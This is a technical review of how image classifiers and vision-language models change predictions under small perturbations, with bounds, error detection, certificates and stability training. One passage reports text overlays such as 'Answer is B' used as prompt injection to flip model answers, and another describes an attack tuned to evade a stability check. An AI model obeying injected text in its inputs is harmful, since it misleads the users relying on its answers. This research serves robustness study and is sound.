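DINOv2 predicts the same label in 97.60% of random trials, but only 93.45% of images keep the same label under every shift. So for about one image in fifteen, at least one single-pixel shift changes the label. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the 93.45% figure is about 0.8 percentage points, so the small gap between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L could be due to chance.

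Shifman and Weiss report in their abstract that a one-pixel translation significantly changes the representation of "approximately 40%" of test images. This is the worst-case share of images whose retrieved neighbour changes under at least one of several shifts, which is 37.6% with DINOv2 and 43.0% with OpenCLIP. At least one shift changes the label for 6.6% of images with DINOv2 and 14.6% with OpenCLIP. A single random shift changes DINOv2's retrieved neighbour only 15.2% of the time.

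A different nearest neighbour may not mean that the representation has changed significantly. All 1,300 candidates show the same kind of object, so several may be almost equally similar to the test image, and a tiny change in the representation can then make a different one the nearest. In one example, Shifman and Weiss moved the window to 1,024 positions over a photograph of a lens cap, and DINOv2 retrieved only four different pictures. It seems more likely that these four were almost equally similar to the photograph than that the representation changed drastically.

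Larger shifts widen the gap between random and worst-case consistency. When Shifman and Weiss raised the maximum shift from one pixel to nine, the random consistency of DINOv2's labels fell from 97.60% to 95.87%, while their worst-case consistency fell from 93.45% to 84.16%. Worst-case consistency falls faster largely because the label must stay the same under more shifts. Moving an image by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically gives eight shifted positions, while moving it by up to nine gives 360. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same set of shifts.

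### Flips gather on a minority of images

The random and worst-case figures, together with the number of shifts per image, show how unevenly flips are spread. In a proof about their method for reducing flips, Shifman and Weiss count all windows within one pixel of the original, including diagonal moves, which implies eight shifts.

DINOv2's label flips in 2.4% of random trials. If every shift of every image had an independent 2.4% chance of causing a flip, the share of images that flip at least once would be

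$$1 - (1 - 0.024)^8 \approx 17.7\%.$$

The observed share is 6.55%. The conclusion doesn't depend on the diagonal moves, because even four independent shifts would affect 9.3% of images. The same calculation for all five models, with eight shifts, gives:

| Model | Comparisons that flip (%) | Images that flip at least once (%) | Expected share if independent (%) | Flips per affected image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
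| ResNet-50 | 5.50 | 13.55 | 36.4 | 3.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.90 | 10.21 | 27.3 | 3.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.08 | 5.65 | 15.5 | 2.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.56 | 14.63 | 36.7 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.40 | 6.55 | 17.7 | 2.9 |

In every model, an affected image changes label under about three of the eight one-pixel shifts. DINOv2's average flip rate of 2.4% therefore poorly describes the risk for a single image. For most images, none of the shifts changes DINOv2's label, but for the other 6.55%, a random shift changes it more than a third of the time.

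One probable reason is that some images have two nearly tied classes, so many small changes can change the prediction. The test design also contributes, because all eight comparisons use the same unshifted image. If that image gets an unusual label and its shifted versions all get the usual one, the test records eight flips.

Failures also concentrate on certain images when the images are photographed again. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images and copies of them photographed from a screen or from paper. For each classifier, they ranked the images it labelled correctly by the average probability it gave the correct class under synthetic corruptions. The fifth with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on mild screen copies and 45% of those on mild print copies. They counted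 only changes from right to wrong as failures, and the "mild" conditions include some with average accuracy as low as 40%, so many of the copies differ from the originals by much more than a one-pixel shift.

### Repeated tests of vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in text. If the possible answers are fixed, a tester can count flips just as with a classifier. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, define two measures for a perturbation type $v$:

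$$\mathrm{IFR}_v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_v|}\sum_{(x,x')\in\mathcal{I}_v}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x')\neq\hat y(x)\big], \qquad \mathrm{IV}_v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, x'\in v(x):\hat y(x')\neq\hat y(x)\big].$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for image $x$, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of original images, $v(x)$ contains the perturbed versions of $x$, and $\mathcal{I}_v$ contains all pairs of an original and a perturbed version. The instance flip rate (IFR) is the share of trials in which the prediction flips, and image vulnerability (IV) is the share of images whose prediction flips at least once. They correspond to $F$ and $V$ above.

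Wani and colleagues tested eight models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3 families on questions from three benchmarks. SEEDBench has multiple-choice questions about images, MMMU has harder questions from many academic subjects, and POPE has yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The researchers counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so random variation in text generation could not cause flips. The next table shows the results for the smallest Qwen3-VL model on SEEDBench, averaged over four samples of 3,500 images.

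| Perturbation | Trials per image | IFR (%) | IV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Padding or cropping by 4 to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| Scaling to 90% | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Scaling with padding | 2 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| Text naming an answer | up to 3 | 19.2 | 23.9 |

A single shift changes the prediction less often than scaling does. Shifting has twice the IV of scaling only because each image gets eight shifts and one scaling. For scaling, IV equals the share of trials that change the prediction, because there is only one trial per image.

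The flips are concentrated in a minority of images here too. If each of the eight shifts independently had a 6.2% chance of causing a flip, about 40% of images would be affected, compared with the observed 16.8%. The prediction for an affected image changes under three of the eight shifts on average, as with the ImageNet models.

Across all perturbation types, the answer changed at least once for 37.6% of images. That total includes some changes that are not small in the usual sense. A 30-degree rotation can alter the right answer to a question about position, and the text overlays read "Answer is B" or similar, always naming an option the model had not chosen. Wani and colleagues describe these overlays as a form of prompt injection, an instruction inserted into the input. Random letters in the same place changed only 6.4% of answers, and an empty box changed 4.3%.

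Because shifting an image might change the correct answer, Wani and colleagues also tested 100 images from another dataset with changes that don't move anything in the picture. Gaussian blur flipped 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while changes in brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%. The sample is small, but the results support the view that the flips under shifts are real instability.

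*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), an earlier study of this kind, used the same two counts under other names and applied 27 perturbations to each image. It included two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. On 560 images, cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, and 19% of the images had at least one changed answer. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%.

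Rosenfeld and colleagues also checked whether the same images are unstable for different models. The correlation between pairs of the five open models they compared ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 1 would mean that exactly the same images are stable for both. These correlations are positive but weak, so a list of fragile images for one model is only a rough guide to those for another.

Other recent papers use similar names for different quantities. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "prediction flip rate" with one perturbed version per image, which corresponds to $F$. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), the "answer-flip rate" is the share of questions whose answer changes from right to wrong, so it excludes changes from wrong to right and between two wrong answers. On one multiple-choice benchmark, it was 5.1% to 5.5% for the most fragile models, Gemma-3-12B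 and the InternVL3.5 family.

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports much higher figures. With changes in exposure, Qwen3-VL-8B's flips amounted to 19.1% of the clean examples for questions about robot scenes and 42.7% for questions that need several steps of reasoning. These percentages describe example sets used to test a method for correcting flips, so they are not estimates of how often flips occur in general.

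### Answers that stay the same while the representation moves

A model's internal values can change a lot without changing which option scores highest. Wani and colleagues call this change representation drift. They measured it as the cosine distance between the model's last-layer vectors for the original and perturbed images, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, and compared it with the average distance between unrelated images.

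For the smallest Qwen3-VL model, shifts moved the representation of the generated answer by 4.1% of the distance between unrelated images, and rotation moved it by 8.8%. Text overlays moved it by 77.7%, although the model chose the same option in four-fifths of trials. The text-overlay average includes trials in which the option changed, but these would contribute only about 19 of the 77.7 percentage points even if each had moved the representation by the full distance between unrelated images.

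The finding is strong for text overlays in this model and much weaker elsewhere. In Gemma-3-4B, text overlays moved the same representation by only about 18% of the distance between unrelated images. Some of the distance may reflect different wording, because the measurement uses an answer that the model writes in its own words. Ordinary shifts and crops cause little drift in either model, so there is little evidence that they cause a large hidden change.

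Drift in the internal values is still related to flips in the prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared hundreds of pairs of perturbations of the same input, only one of which changed the prediction. On average, the perturbation that changed the prediction moved the internal values at least as far in every layer as the one that didn't.

### Neighbouring frames of real video

Synthetic perturbations change one thing at a time, by an amount that the designer chooses. In a real video, the camera, the object and the light can all change at once. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, used YouTube clips of objects from 23 classes. They took one frame from each clip, along with the five frames before and after it at 15 frames per second. For a frame $x$ with correct label $y$ and a neighbouring frame $x'$, their measure is

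$$P\big(f(x') = y \,\big|\, f(x) = y\big),$$

the chance that the neighbour gets the correct label, given that the first frame did. Unlike consistency, this leaves out all clips in which the first frame has a wrong label.

Pixel values change far more between neighbouring frames than between an image and its adversarial version. Gu and colleagues measured the largest change in any single pixel value between frames 66 milliseconds apart. It averaged 213 on a scale of 0 to 255, while studies of adversarial images commonly allow at most 16. Fewer than 0.01% of the frame pairs with a new classification error fell within that limit. The frames can still look alike, because a sharp edge that moves by one pixel can produce such a large change.

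Researchers can also use real video to check which synthetic tests are good substitutes for it. Across 24 trained models, Gu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between stability on video and stability under small crop shifts. The correlation was 0.96 for changes in colour saturation, 0.65 for Gaussian noise and −0.1 for pixelation. The result for shifts supports using them to rank models when no suitable video is available. But the 24 models are 12 designs, each trained once from scratch and once from a network already trained on ImageNet. The pretrained models were more accurate and generally more stable, and this difference may explain part of the high correlation.

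Gu and colleagues did not have people check that neighbouring frames looked alike. The best classifiers they tested lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, and fast motion might explain a drop that small. Shankar and colleagues added human review for this reason. They attribute their larger median drops of 16 and 10 points mainly to requiring the correct label on every frame of a clip. The results are compatible, because with about 20 neighbours per clip, a 3% error rate per frame could affect anywhere from 3% to 60% of clips.

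The review reduced the drop only slightly. For a 152-layer ResNet trained further on video frames, the drop fell from 16.2 to 14.4 points on one dataset and from 10.0 to 8.9 on the other, so mislabelled or visibly different frames explain about a tenth of it.

Video compression is another possible cause, since some frames are stored only as differences from others. Shankar and colleagues removed each type of compressed frame in turn, and the drop for the same network stayed between 10.2 and 14.4 points, compared with 14.6 on all frames in that analysis. Some of the reduction is expected, because the network has fewer chances to fail when a clip has fewer frames.

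The frames that cause errors differ between models. Shankar and colleagues tested every model on the same frame from each clip, choosing the one that the most models got wrong. Accuracy fell substantially, but by less than when they picked the worst frame for each model separately.

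## How consistency relates to accuracy and confidence

A model's accuracy limits how often its predictions can flip. The exact relationship follows from sorting flips by what they do to correctness.

### Three kinds of flip and two bounds

Suppose a perturbation leaves every image's correct label unchanged. A flip from a right prediction to a wrong one then lowers accuracy, a flip from wrong to right raises it, and a flip from one wrong label to another leaves it the same.

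Let $a$ be the share of images that go from right to wrong, $b$ the share that go from wrong to right, $c$ the share that go from one wrong label to another, and $d$ the share that keep the same wrong label. The error rates on the two versions, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the flip probability $F$ are

$$e_1 = b + c + d, \qquad e_2 = a + c + d, \qquad F = a + b + c.$$

Subtracting the error rates gives $e_1 - e_2 = b - a$, whose size cannot exceed $a + b$ and so cannot exceed $F$. Adding them gives $e_1 + e_2 = F + c + 2d$, which is at least $F$. Together,

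$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; F \;\le\; e_1 + e_2.$$

If a model's error rate is 10% on the original images and 15% on the perturbed ones, its flip probability is between 5% and 25%.

An error rate is the distance between a list of predictions and the correct labels, and a flip probability is the distance between two lists of predictions. The two lists' error rates and the flip probability between them therefore obey the triangle inequality, so none of the three can exceed the sum of the other two. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses this inequality for two separately trained models with two possible labels. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves the upper bound on how often two models disagree, for any number of labels.

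The bounds hold only if the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so a classifier that labels both images correctly must change its prediction.

Three hypothetical models show how loose the bounds are. Each labels 1,000 images and their perturbed versions and gets 100 wrong in each set, so all three have 90% accuracy on both sets.

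| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong label | Same wrong label | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Models A and C have the same accuracy before and after the perturbation but differ in consistency. Model A makes the same mistakes both times, while Model C misclassifies a completely different set of images after the perturbation.

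Higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible flip rate but does not determine the actual rate. A model with 25% error on both the original and perturbed images can flip on at most 50% of them, and a model with 5% error on both can flip on at most 10%. ResNet-50, with a clean error of 23.9%, flips in 7.9% of ImageNet-P comparisons, so a model with only 5% error could still, in principle, flip more often than ResNet-50. A method that raises accuracy, as self-training can, rules out a high flip rate only once errors are rare.

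Similar limits apply when comparing the mistakes of two different classifiers. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) counts two classifiers as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and notes that their accuracies limit the possible levels of agreement. For example, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate must agree in this sense on at least 80% of images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) therefore advises against interpreting an agreement score without the two classifiers' accuracies.

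### How closely flips follow errors in practice

The flip probabilities of real networks fall in a much narrower range than the bounds allow. Six of the seven standard networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested have an average flip probability between 32% and 35% of their clean error, and the seventh, SqueezeNet, is at 40%. For networks trained in the ordinary way, clean error therefore predicts fairly well how often they flip.

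Clean error does not predict the flip rate well enough to replace measuring it. VGG-19 with batch normalisation and DenseNet-121 have similar clean errors, 25.8% and 25.6%, but their mean flip rates are 65.1 and 56.4. DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50 both have a clean error of 22.9%, but their mean flip rates are 46.9 and 52.4. Training methods can weaken the relationship further, since adversarial training can produce a model with few flips and a high clean error.

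The strongest evidence for a close link comes from Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, who compared 150 ImageNet models. They scored each pair of image versions with what they call effective invariance:

$$\mathrm{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p \,\hat p_t} & \text{if the two predicted labels agree,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

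Here $\hat p$ and $\hat p_t$ are the probabilities of the top class on the original and the transformed image. On the ordinary validation images, the correlation between accuracy and average EI was about 0.93 for rotation and 0.90 for removing colour.

These correlations are weaker evidence about flips than they seem, because EI rewards confidence as well as agreement. A model that never flips scores 0.95 if its top probability is always 95%, but only 0.6 if it is always 60%. Deng and colleagues also rotated the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which are much larger changes than the small perturbations discussed here. When they counted agreement alone, the trend was still clear on the validation images, but it was weaker than EI's on harder datasets such as sketches. They add that networks designed to ignore rotation may not follow the trend at all.

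### The logit margin

Confidence is more directly related to flips than accuracy is. Logits are the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and the logit margin $\gamma$ is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. Softmax makes the top class $e^{\gamma}$ times as probable as the runner-up, so the top class is 1.1 times as probable at a margin of 0.1 and 7.4 times as probable at a margin of 2.

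A perturbation adds some amount $\Delta_j$ to the logit of each class $j$. The overall size of the change is $\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a flip is possible only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|.$$

The proof uses only basic algebra. Let $A$ be the top class on the original image and $B$ the class that replaces it after the perturbation, and let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be their logits on the original image.

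1. After the perturbation, $B$ scores at least as high as $A$, so $z_B + \Delta_B \ge z_A + \Delta_A$.
2. Rearranging gives $z_A - z_B \le \Delta_B - \Delta_A$.
3. Class $B$ originally scored no higher than the runner-up, so the margin $\gamma$ is at most $z_A - z_B$. Hence $\gamma \le \Delta_B - \Delta_A \le |\Delta_A| + |\Delta_B|$.
4. A square is never negative, so $(|\Delta_A| - |\Delta_B|)^2 \ge 0$, which means that $2|\Delta_A||\Delta_B| \le \Delta_A^2 + \Delta_B^2$. It follows that $(|\Delta_A| + |\Delta_B|)^2 \le 2(\Delta_A^2 + \Delta_B^2)$.
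5. Taking square roots gives $|\Delta_A| + |\Delta_B| \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta_A^2 + \Delta_B^2}$. The changes to the other classes can only add to $\|\Delta\|$, so the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$.

Take a classifier with three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, which has a margin of 2.

| Change in the logits | New logits | $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
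| −0.5, +0.5, 0 | 4.5, 3.5, 1 | 1.0 | no flip |
| −1, +1, 0 | 4, 4, 1 | 2.0 | tie |
| −1.2, +1.2, 0 | 3.8, 4.2, 1 | 2.4 | flip |
| 0, 0, +3 | 5, 3, 4 | 4.2 | no flip |
| +2, +2, +2 | 7, 5, 3 | 4.9 | no flip |

Only the change of −0.5 and +0.5 is small enough for the inequality to rule out a flip in advance. The tie shows that no factor smaller than $\sqrt{2}$ would work. A large change does not always cause a flip. Raising the third logit by 3 still leaves it below the largest logit, and raising all three logits equally does not change the probabilities.

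The inequality holds for any classifier and any change to the image. It does not depend on the correct label, so a wrong prediction with a wide margin is as hard to flip as a correct one with the same margin.

### From stable to trustworthy

Several methods for spotting a classifier's mistakes rest on the idea that a prediction that survives small changes deserves trust. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

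1. The perturbations leave the correct label unchanged.
2. The classifier gives the same label to all the perturbed versions.
3. Wrong predictions change more often than right ones.
4. The classifier's confidence on the original image does not already contain this information.

The conclusion is that a stable prediction is more likely to be right than its confidence alone suggests.

The first two premises are not enough, because a classifier can be consistently wrong.

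Stable predictions are more likely to be right than the classifier's predictions overall only if wrong predictions are less stable than right ones. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images, and that 95% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones stay the same when the images are perturbed. The unchanged predictions are then right about 86% of the time. If 95% of the wrong predictions also stay the same, the figure remains 80%, and the test does not help separate right predictions from wrong ones. A constant classifier is the extreme case because none of its predictions change, whether right or wrong.

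On average, wrong predictions seem to be less stable than correct ones. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet repeatedly, with different random starting points, and compared pairs of the resulting models. The two models disagreed on 15.2% of test images overall, 5.9% of correctly classified images and 44.8% of misclassified ones. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models on the same image, not one model on two versions of an image. However, when two classes are nearly tied, the prediction could easily change in either situation.

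### Testing stability against confidence

Kalita and Singh tested whether stability reveals anything that confidence does not. Their Decision Consistency Framework applies six mild changes to each image: a rotation by 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a slight blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75. Label stability $S$ is the share of the six that leave the predicted label unchanged. Confidence deviation $D$ is the average change in the top probability. The consistency score combines them:

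$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D).$$

A prediction that survives five of the six changes, with its top probability moving by 0.06 on average, scores about 0.89.

To check that the perturbations preserve the correct label, Kalita and Singh showed a vision-language model 360 perturbed and 60 unperturbed images from three of their four datasets. It named the original class for all 420, although no people checked the images. The size of the pixel change was a poor guide to how many predictions flipped. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression altered the pixels about half as much as the brightness change did, but it flipped 21.7% of their convolutional networks' predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness.

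They then used each score to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The standard measure of this separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The simplest alternative to the consistency score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class.

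The comparison covered 201 evaluations in five groups of models. "Frozen" means that Kalita and Singh took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a new final layer.

| Models (evaluations) | Maximum softmax probability | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (48) | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers (36) | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
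| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 (42) | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed designs (39) | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of final layers (36) | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score did worse in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Computing the score also requires seven runs of the network per image instead of one, and in practice took 8 to 15 times as long.

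Label stability alone distinguishes right from wrong predictions with an AUROC well above 0.5, so wrong predictions tend to be less stable. But confidence already provides most of this information. Among predictions with a top probability of at least 90%, where a second signal would be most useful, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin.

This follows from the margin inequality, in which a flip depends on the margin and on how far the perturbation moves the logits. A single run of the network already gives the margin, so stability can add information only if perturbations move the logits of wrong predictions differently from those of right predictions with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the images into ten groups by margin and checking, within each group, whether the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong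 ones. The AUROC was 0.515, which is almost chance. The perturbations moved the logits of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and most of the predictions that flipped had small margins.

Earlier results were more favourable to stability as a way to detect errors. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, measured how much the class probabilities change when an ImageNet picture is altered. On one network, this stability score had an AUROC of 0.852, slightly higher than the 0.842 for the maximum softmax probability.

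In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) trained a small neural network to detect errors. It did better, with an AUROC of 0.875 on ImageNet, but much of its advantage came from the unaltered image's logits, which alone gave 0.866. The altered versions helped more on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, where they raised the detector's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.846.

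The findings are compatible, because the trained detector uses the leading logits for every version of the image, not just whether the label changed. It may have learned to do something close to averaging, which can itself improve a confidence estimate. In Kalita and Singh's tests of networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies scored 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the maximum softmax probability. Averaging made no difference in the thirteen mixed designs. Several versions of an image can therefore help detect errors, but counting label changes discards much of the information in them.

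### When confidence is misleading

Stability becomes more useful when something has inflated the classifier's confidence. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 on 19 kinds of corruption. Over all 19, the consistency score was still slightly below the maximum softmax probability, at 0.828 against 0.835, but on the four kinds of noise it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Confidence was a poor guide on these noisy images because its average exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points.

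Blurring was the most useful of the six changes under noise, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise rather than the object.

To benefit from combining stability with confidence, an engineer would need to know what kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh trained models that used both. Adding stability raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same noise as the test images, by 0.067 when it contained other kinds of noise, and by 0.002 when it contained only blur, weather and digital corruptions.

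Kalita and Singh compared consistency with confidence as ways to detect adversarial images. They created the images with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error, and limited the changes to at most 2 on the usual 0–255 scale. The consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the attack made the classifier more confident in the wrong label than it normally is in the right one. Kalita and Singh had predicted before running the experiment that consistency would perform better.

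An attacker who knows about the stability check can evade it, but far fewer of the attacks then change the prediction. Kalita and Singh also tested an attack that rewards wrong predictions for staying stable under the six changes. At a pixel limit of 4 and the strongest reward, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09, so attacked images looked more stable than clean ones. Only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% without the reward. A better attack might both evade the check and change the prediction, so this trade-off is weak evidence of security.

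### Stable but wrong: retinal scans

The claim that wrong predictions are less stable can fail badly when a classifier's errors are systematic. OCTMNIST is a set of small retinal scans in four classes, normal eyes and three conditions. A frozen ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly, but its predictions stayed the same under the perturbations 91.3% of the time. That figure slightly overstates its stability, because the 2-degree rotation left these tiny images unchanged and so could not change a prediction.

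One possible explanation is that the features a network learns from everyday photographs are unsuited to medical scans. Kalita and Singh tested this by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on the scans alone. Its accuracy rose to 75.3% and its label stability to 95.3%, so about a quarter of its predictions were wrong, and most of those were stable.

The mix of classes explains part of the gap between consistency and accuracy. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and normal eyes 47%, while the test set has equal numbers of all four classes. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other predictions. Kalita and Singh adjusted the logits of all their OCTMNIST models for the different class mix. The models then recognised 53% of drusen scans on average, up from 14%, and the gap between average consistency and accuracy shrank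 by about 40%.

They also produced the same failure deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data. A frozen ResNet-18 then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its labels for these pictures stayed the same under 82% of the perturbations. A stability check would falsely reassure a doctor or engineer relying on such a system about the classes it recognises least accurately.

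### A certificate against flips

High confidence can guarantee that a prediction is stable, even though measuring stability adds little to confidence. By the margin inequality, the prediction for an image cannot flip if its margin is larger than $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest movement the perturbations cause. Measuring that movement for every new image would require running the network on all the perturbed versions, which the guarantee is meant to avoid. Kalita and Singh instead estimate it from other images using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past measurements into a guarantee about a new case.

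For an image $x$ and perturbations numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$, define

$$R(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \|\Delta_k(x)\|.$$

An engineer computes $R$ for $n$ calibration images, sorts the values from smallest to largest, and chooses an acceptable risk $\beta$. The threshold $\hat q$ is the value at position $m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The engineer certifies a new image as safe from flips if its margin exceeds $\hat q$. Each new image takes one run of the network, and the calibration images need no labels.

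With 1,000 calibration images and a risk of 5%, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 951st smallest value of $R$. If the certificate covers a new image but a perturbation still changes its prediction, the image's margin is above $\hat q$. By the inequality, the margin is no larger than the image's own $R$, so $R$ is also above $\hat q$. If the new image is drawn in the same way as the calibration images, its $R$ is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it ranks above 951st is therefore at most 50/1,001, just under 5%.

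The phrase "no different in kind" refers to exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. This holds if all the images are drawn at random from the same source. It can fail if the hospital buys a new scanner or the season changes, and the threshold may then be too low.

In 84 evaluations of frozen networks at the 5% risk level, the certificate covered an average of 23.2% of images. Only 0.02% of all images were both certified and flipped, and the highest rate in any evaluation was 0.3%, so the guarantee is very cautious in practice. It is also weaker than it sounds, because the 5% limit is a share of all images. If 23.2% are certified, more than a fifth of those could flip without violating the guarantee.

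The share of images with certified predictions ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. Certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time and the others 82.6%, a gap one would expect because certification selects images with wide margins. The certificate does not guarantee that a prediction is correct, and it covers only the perturbations used in calibration. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where exchangeability no longer holds, a threshold set on clean images certified at most 0.8% of cases, and none of those predictions changed.

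## Training losses that penalise changed outputs

A perturbation can change a prediction only if it moves the class scores far enough to close the gap between the top two, by the margin inequality. Training can therefore make such changes rarer by widening the gap or by making the scores move less. A consistency loss mainly makes the scores move less, by penalising differences between the network's outputs for two versions of an image.

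### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, made a copy $x'$ of each training image $x$ by adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. They then trained the network to minimise

$$L(x,x') = -\log P(y\,|\,x) \;+\; \alpha\Big(-\sum_j P(j\,|\,x)\,\log P(j\,|\,x')\Big),$$

where $P(j\,|\,x)$ is the probability of class $j$, $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The part before $\alpha$ is the usual label loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability on the clean image. The part in brackets compares the outputs for the two versions and ignores the label.

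Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and a network gives the classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 on the clean image and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 on the noisy copy. The label loss is $-\ln 0.70 = 0.357$ and the penalty is 0.899. With the penalty weighted by $\alpha = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.447.

Zheng and colleagues' penalty is the cross-entropy, although they call it the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence (0.097 in the example) plus the entropy of the clean output (0.802), which measures how spread out that output's probabilities are. The KL divergence is zero whenever the two outputs agree, but the cross-entropy is zero only if they also put all the probability on one class, so training with it favours confident outputs as well as stable ones.

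A simpler method is to train on the noisy copy with the correct label, as in data augmentation. Zheng and colleagues tried this on a related task, ranking images by similarity, and the network's score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with strong noise. They attribute the drop to underfitting, meaning that the network no longer learns the original task well. With the stability penalty, the network only has to reproduce its output for the clean image when given the noisy copy, even if that output is uncertain or wrong. Training with this penalty raised the score slightly above the noise-free score, to 7,368.

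Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, trained a ResNet-18 normally on 200 ImageNet classes. They then compared further training on labelled altered images with further training that penalised the KL divergence between the outputs for the original and altered images. When the altered images were thumbnails enlarged to full size, training on labels lowered accuracy on JPEG-compressed images by nearly 10%, even at the best setting. The KL penalty caused no such loss. For rotations, where neither image is the natural reference, averaging the KL divergence in both directions worked better than using one direction.

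Both papers measured accuracy on altered images, which is only indirect evidence about flips. In Zheng and colleagues' ImageNet test, stability training left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged (77.8% without it and 77.9% with it) and raised accuracy on heavily compressed JPEGs from 61.1% to 67.9%. The drop in accuracy is a lower bound on the flip rate, so heavy compression flipped at least 16.7% of the ordinary network's predictions and at least 10.0% of the stabilised network's. The true flip rates could still have been equal.

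### A one-point gain on ImageNet-P

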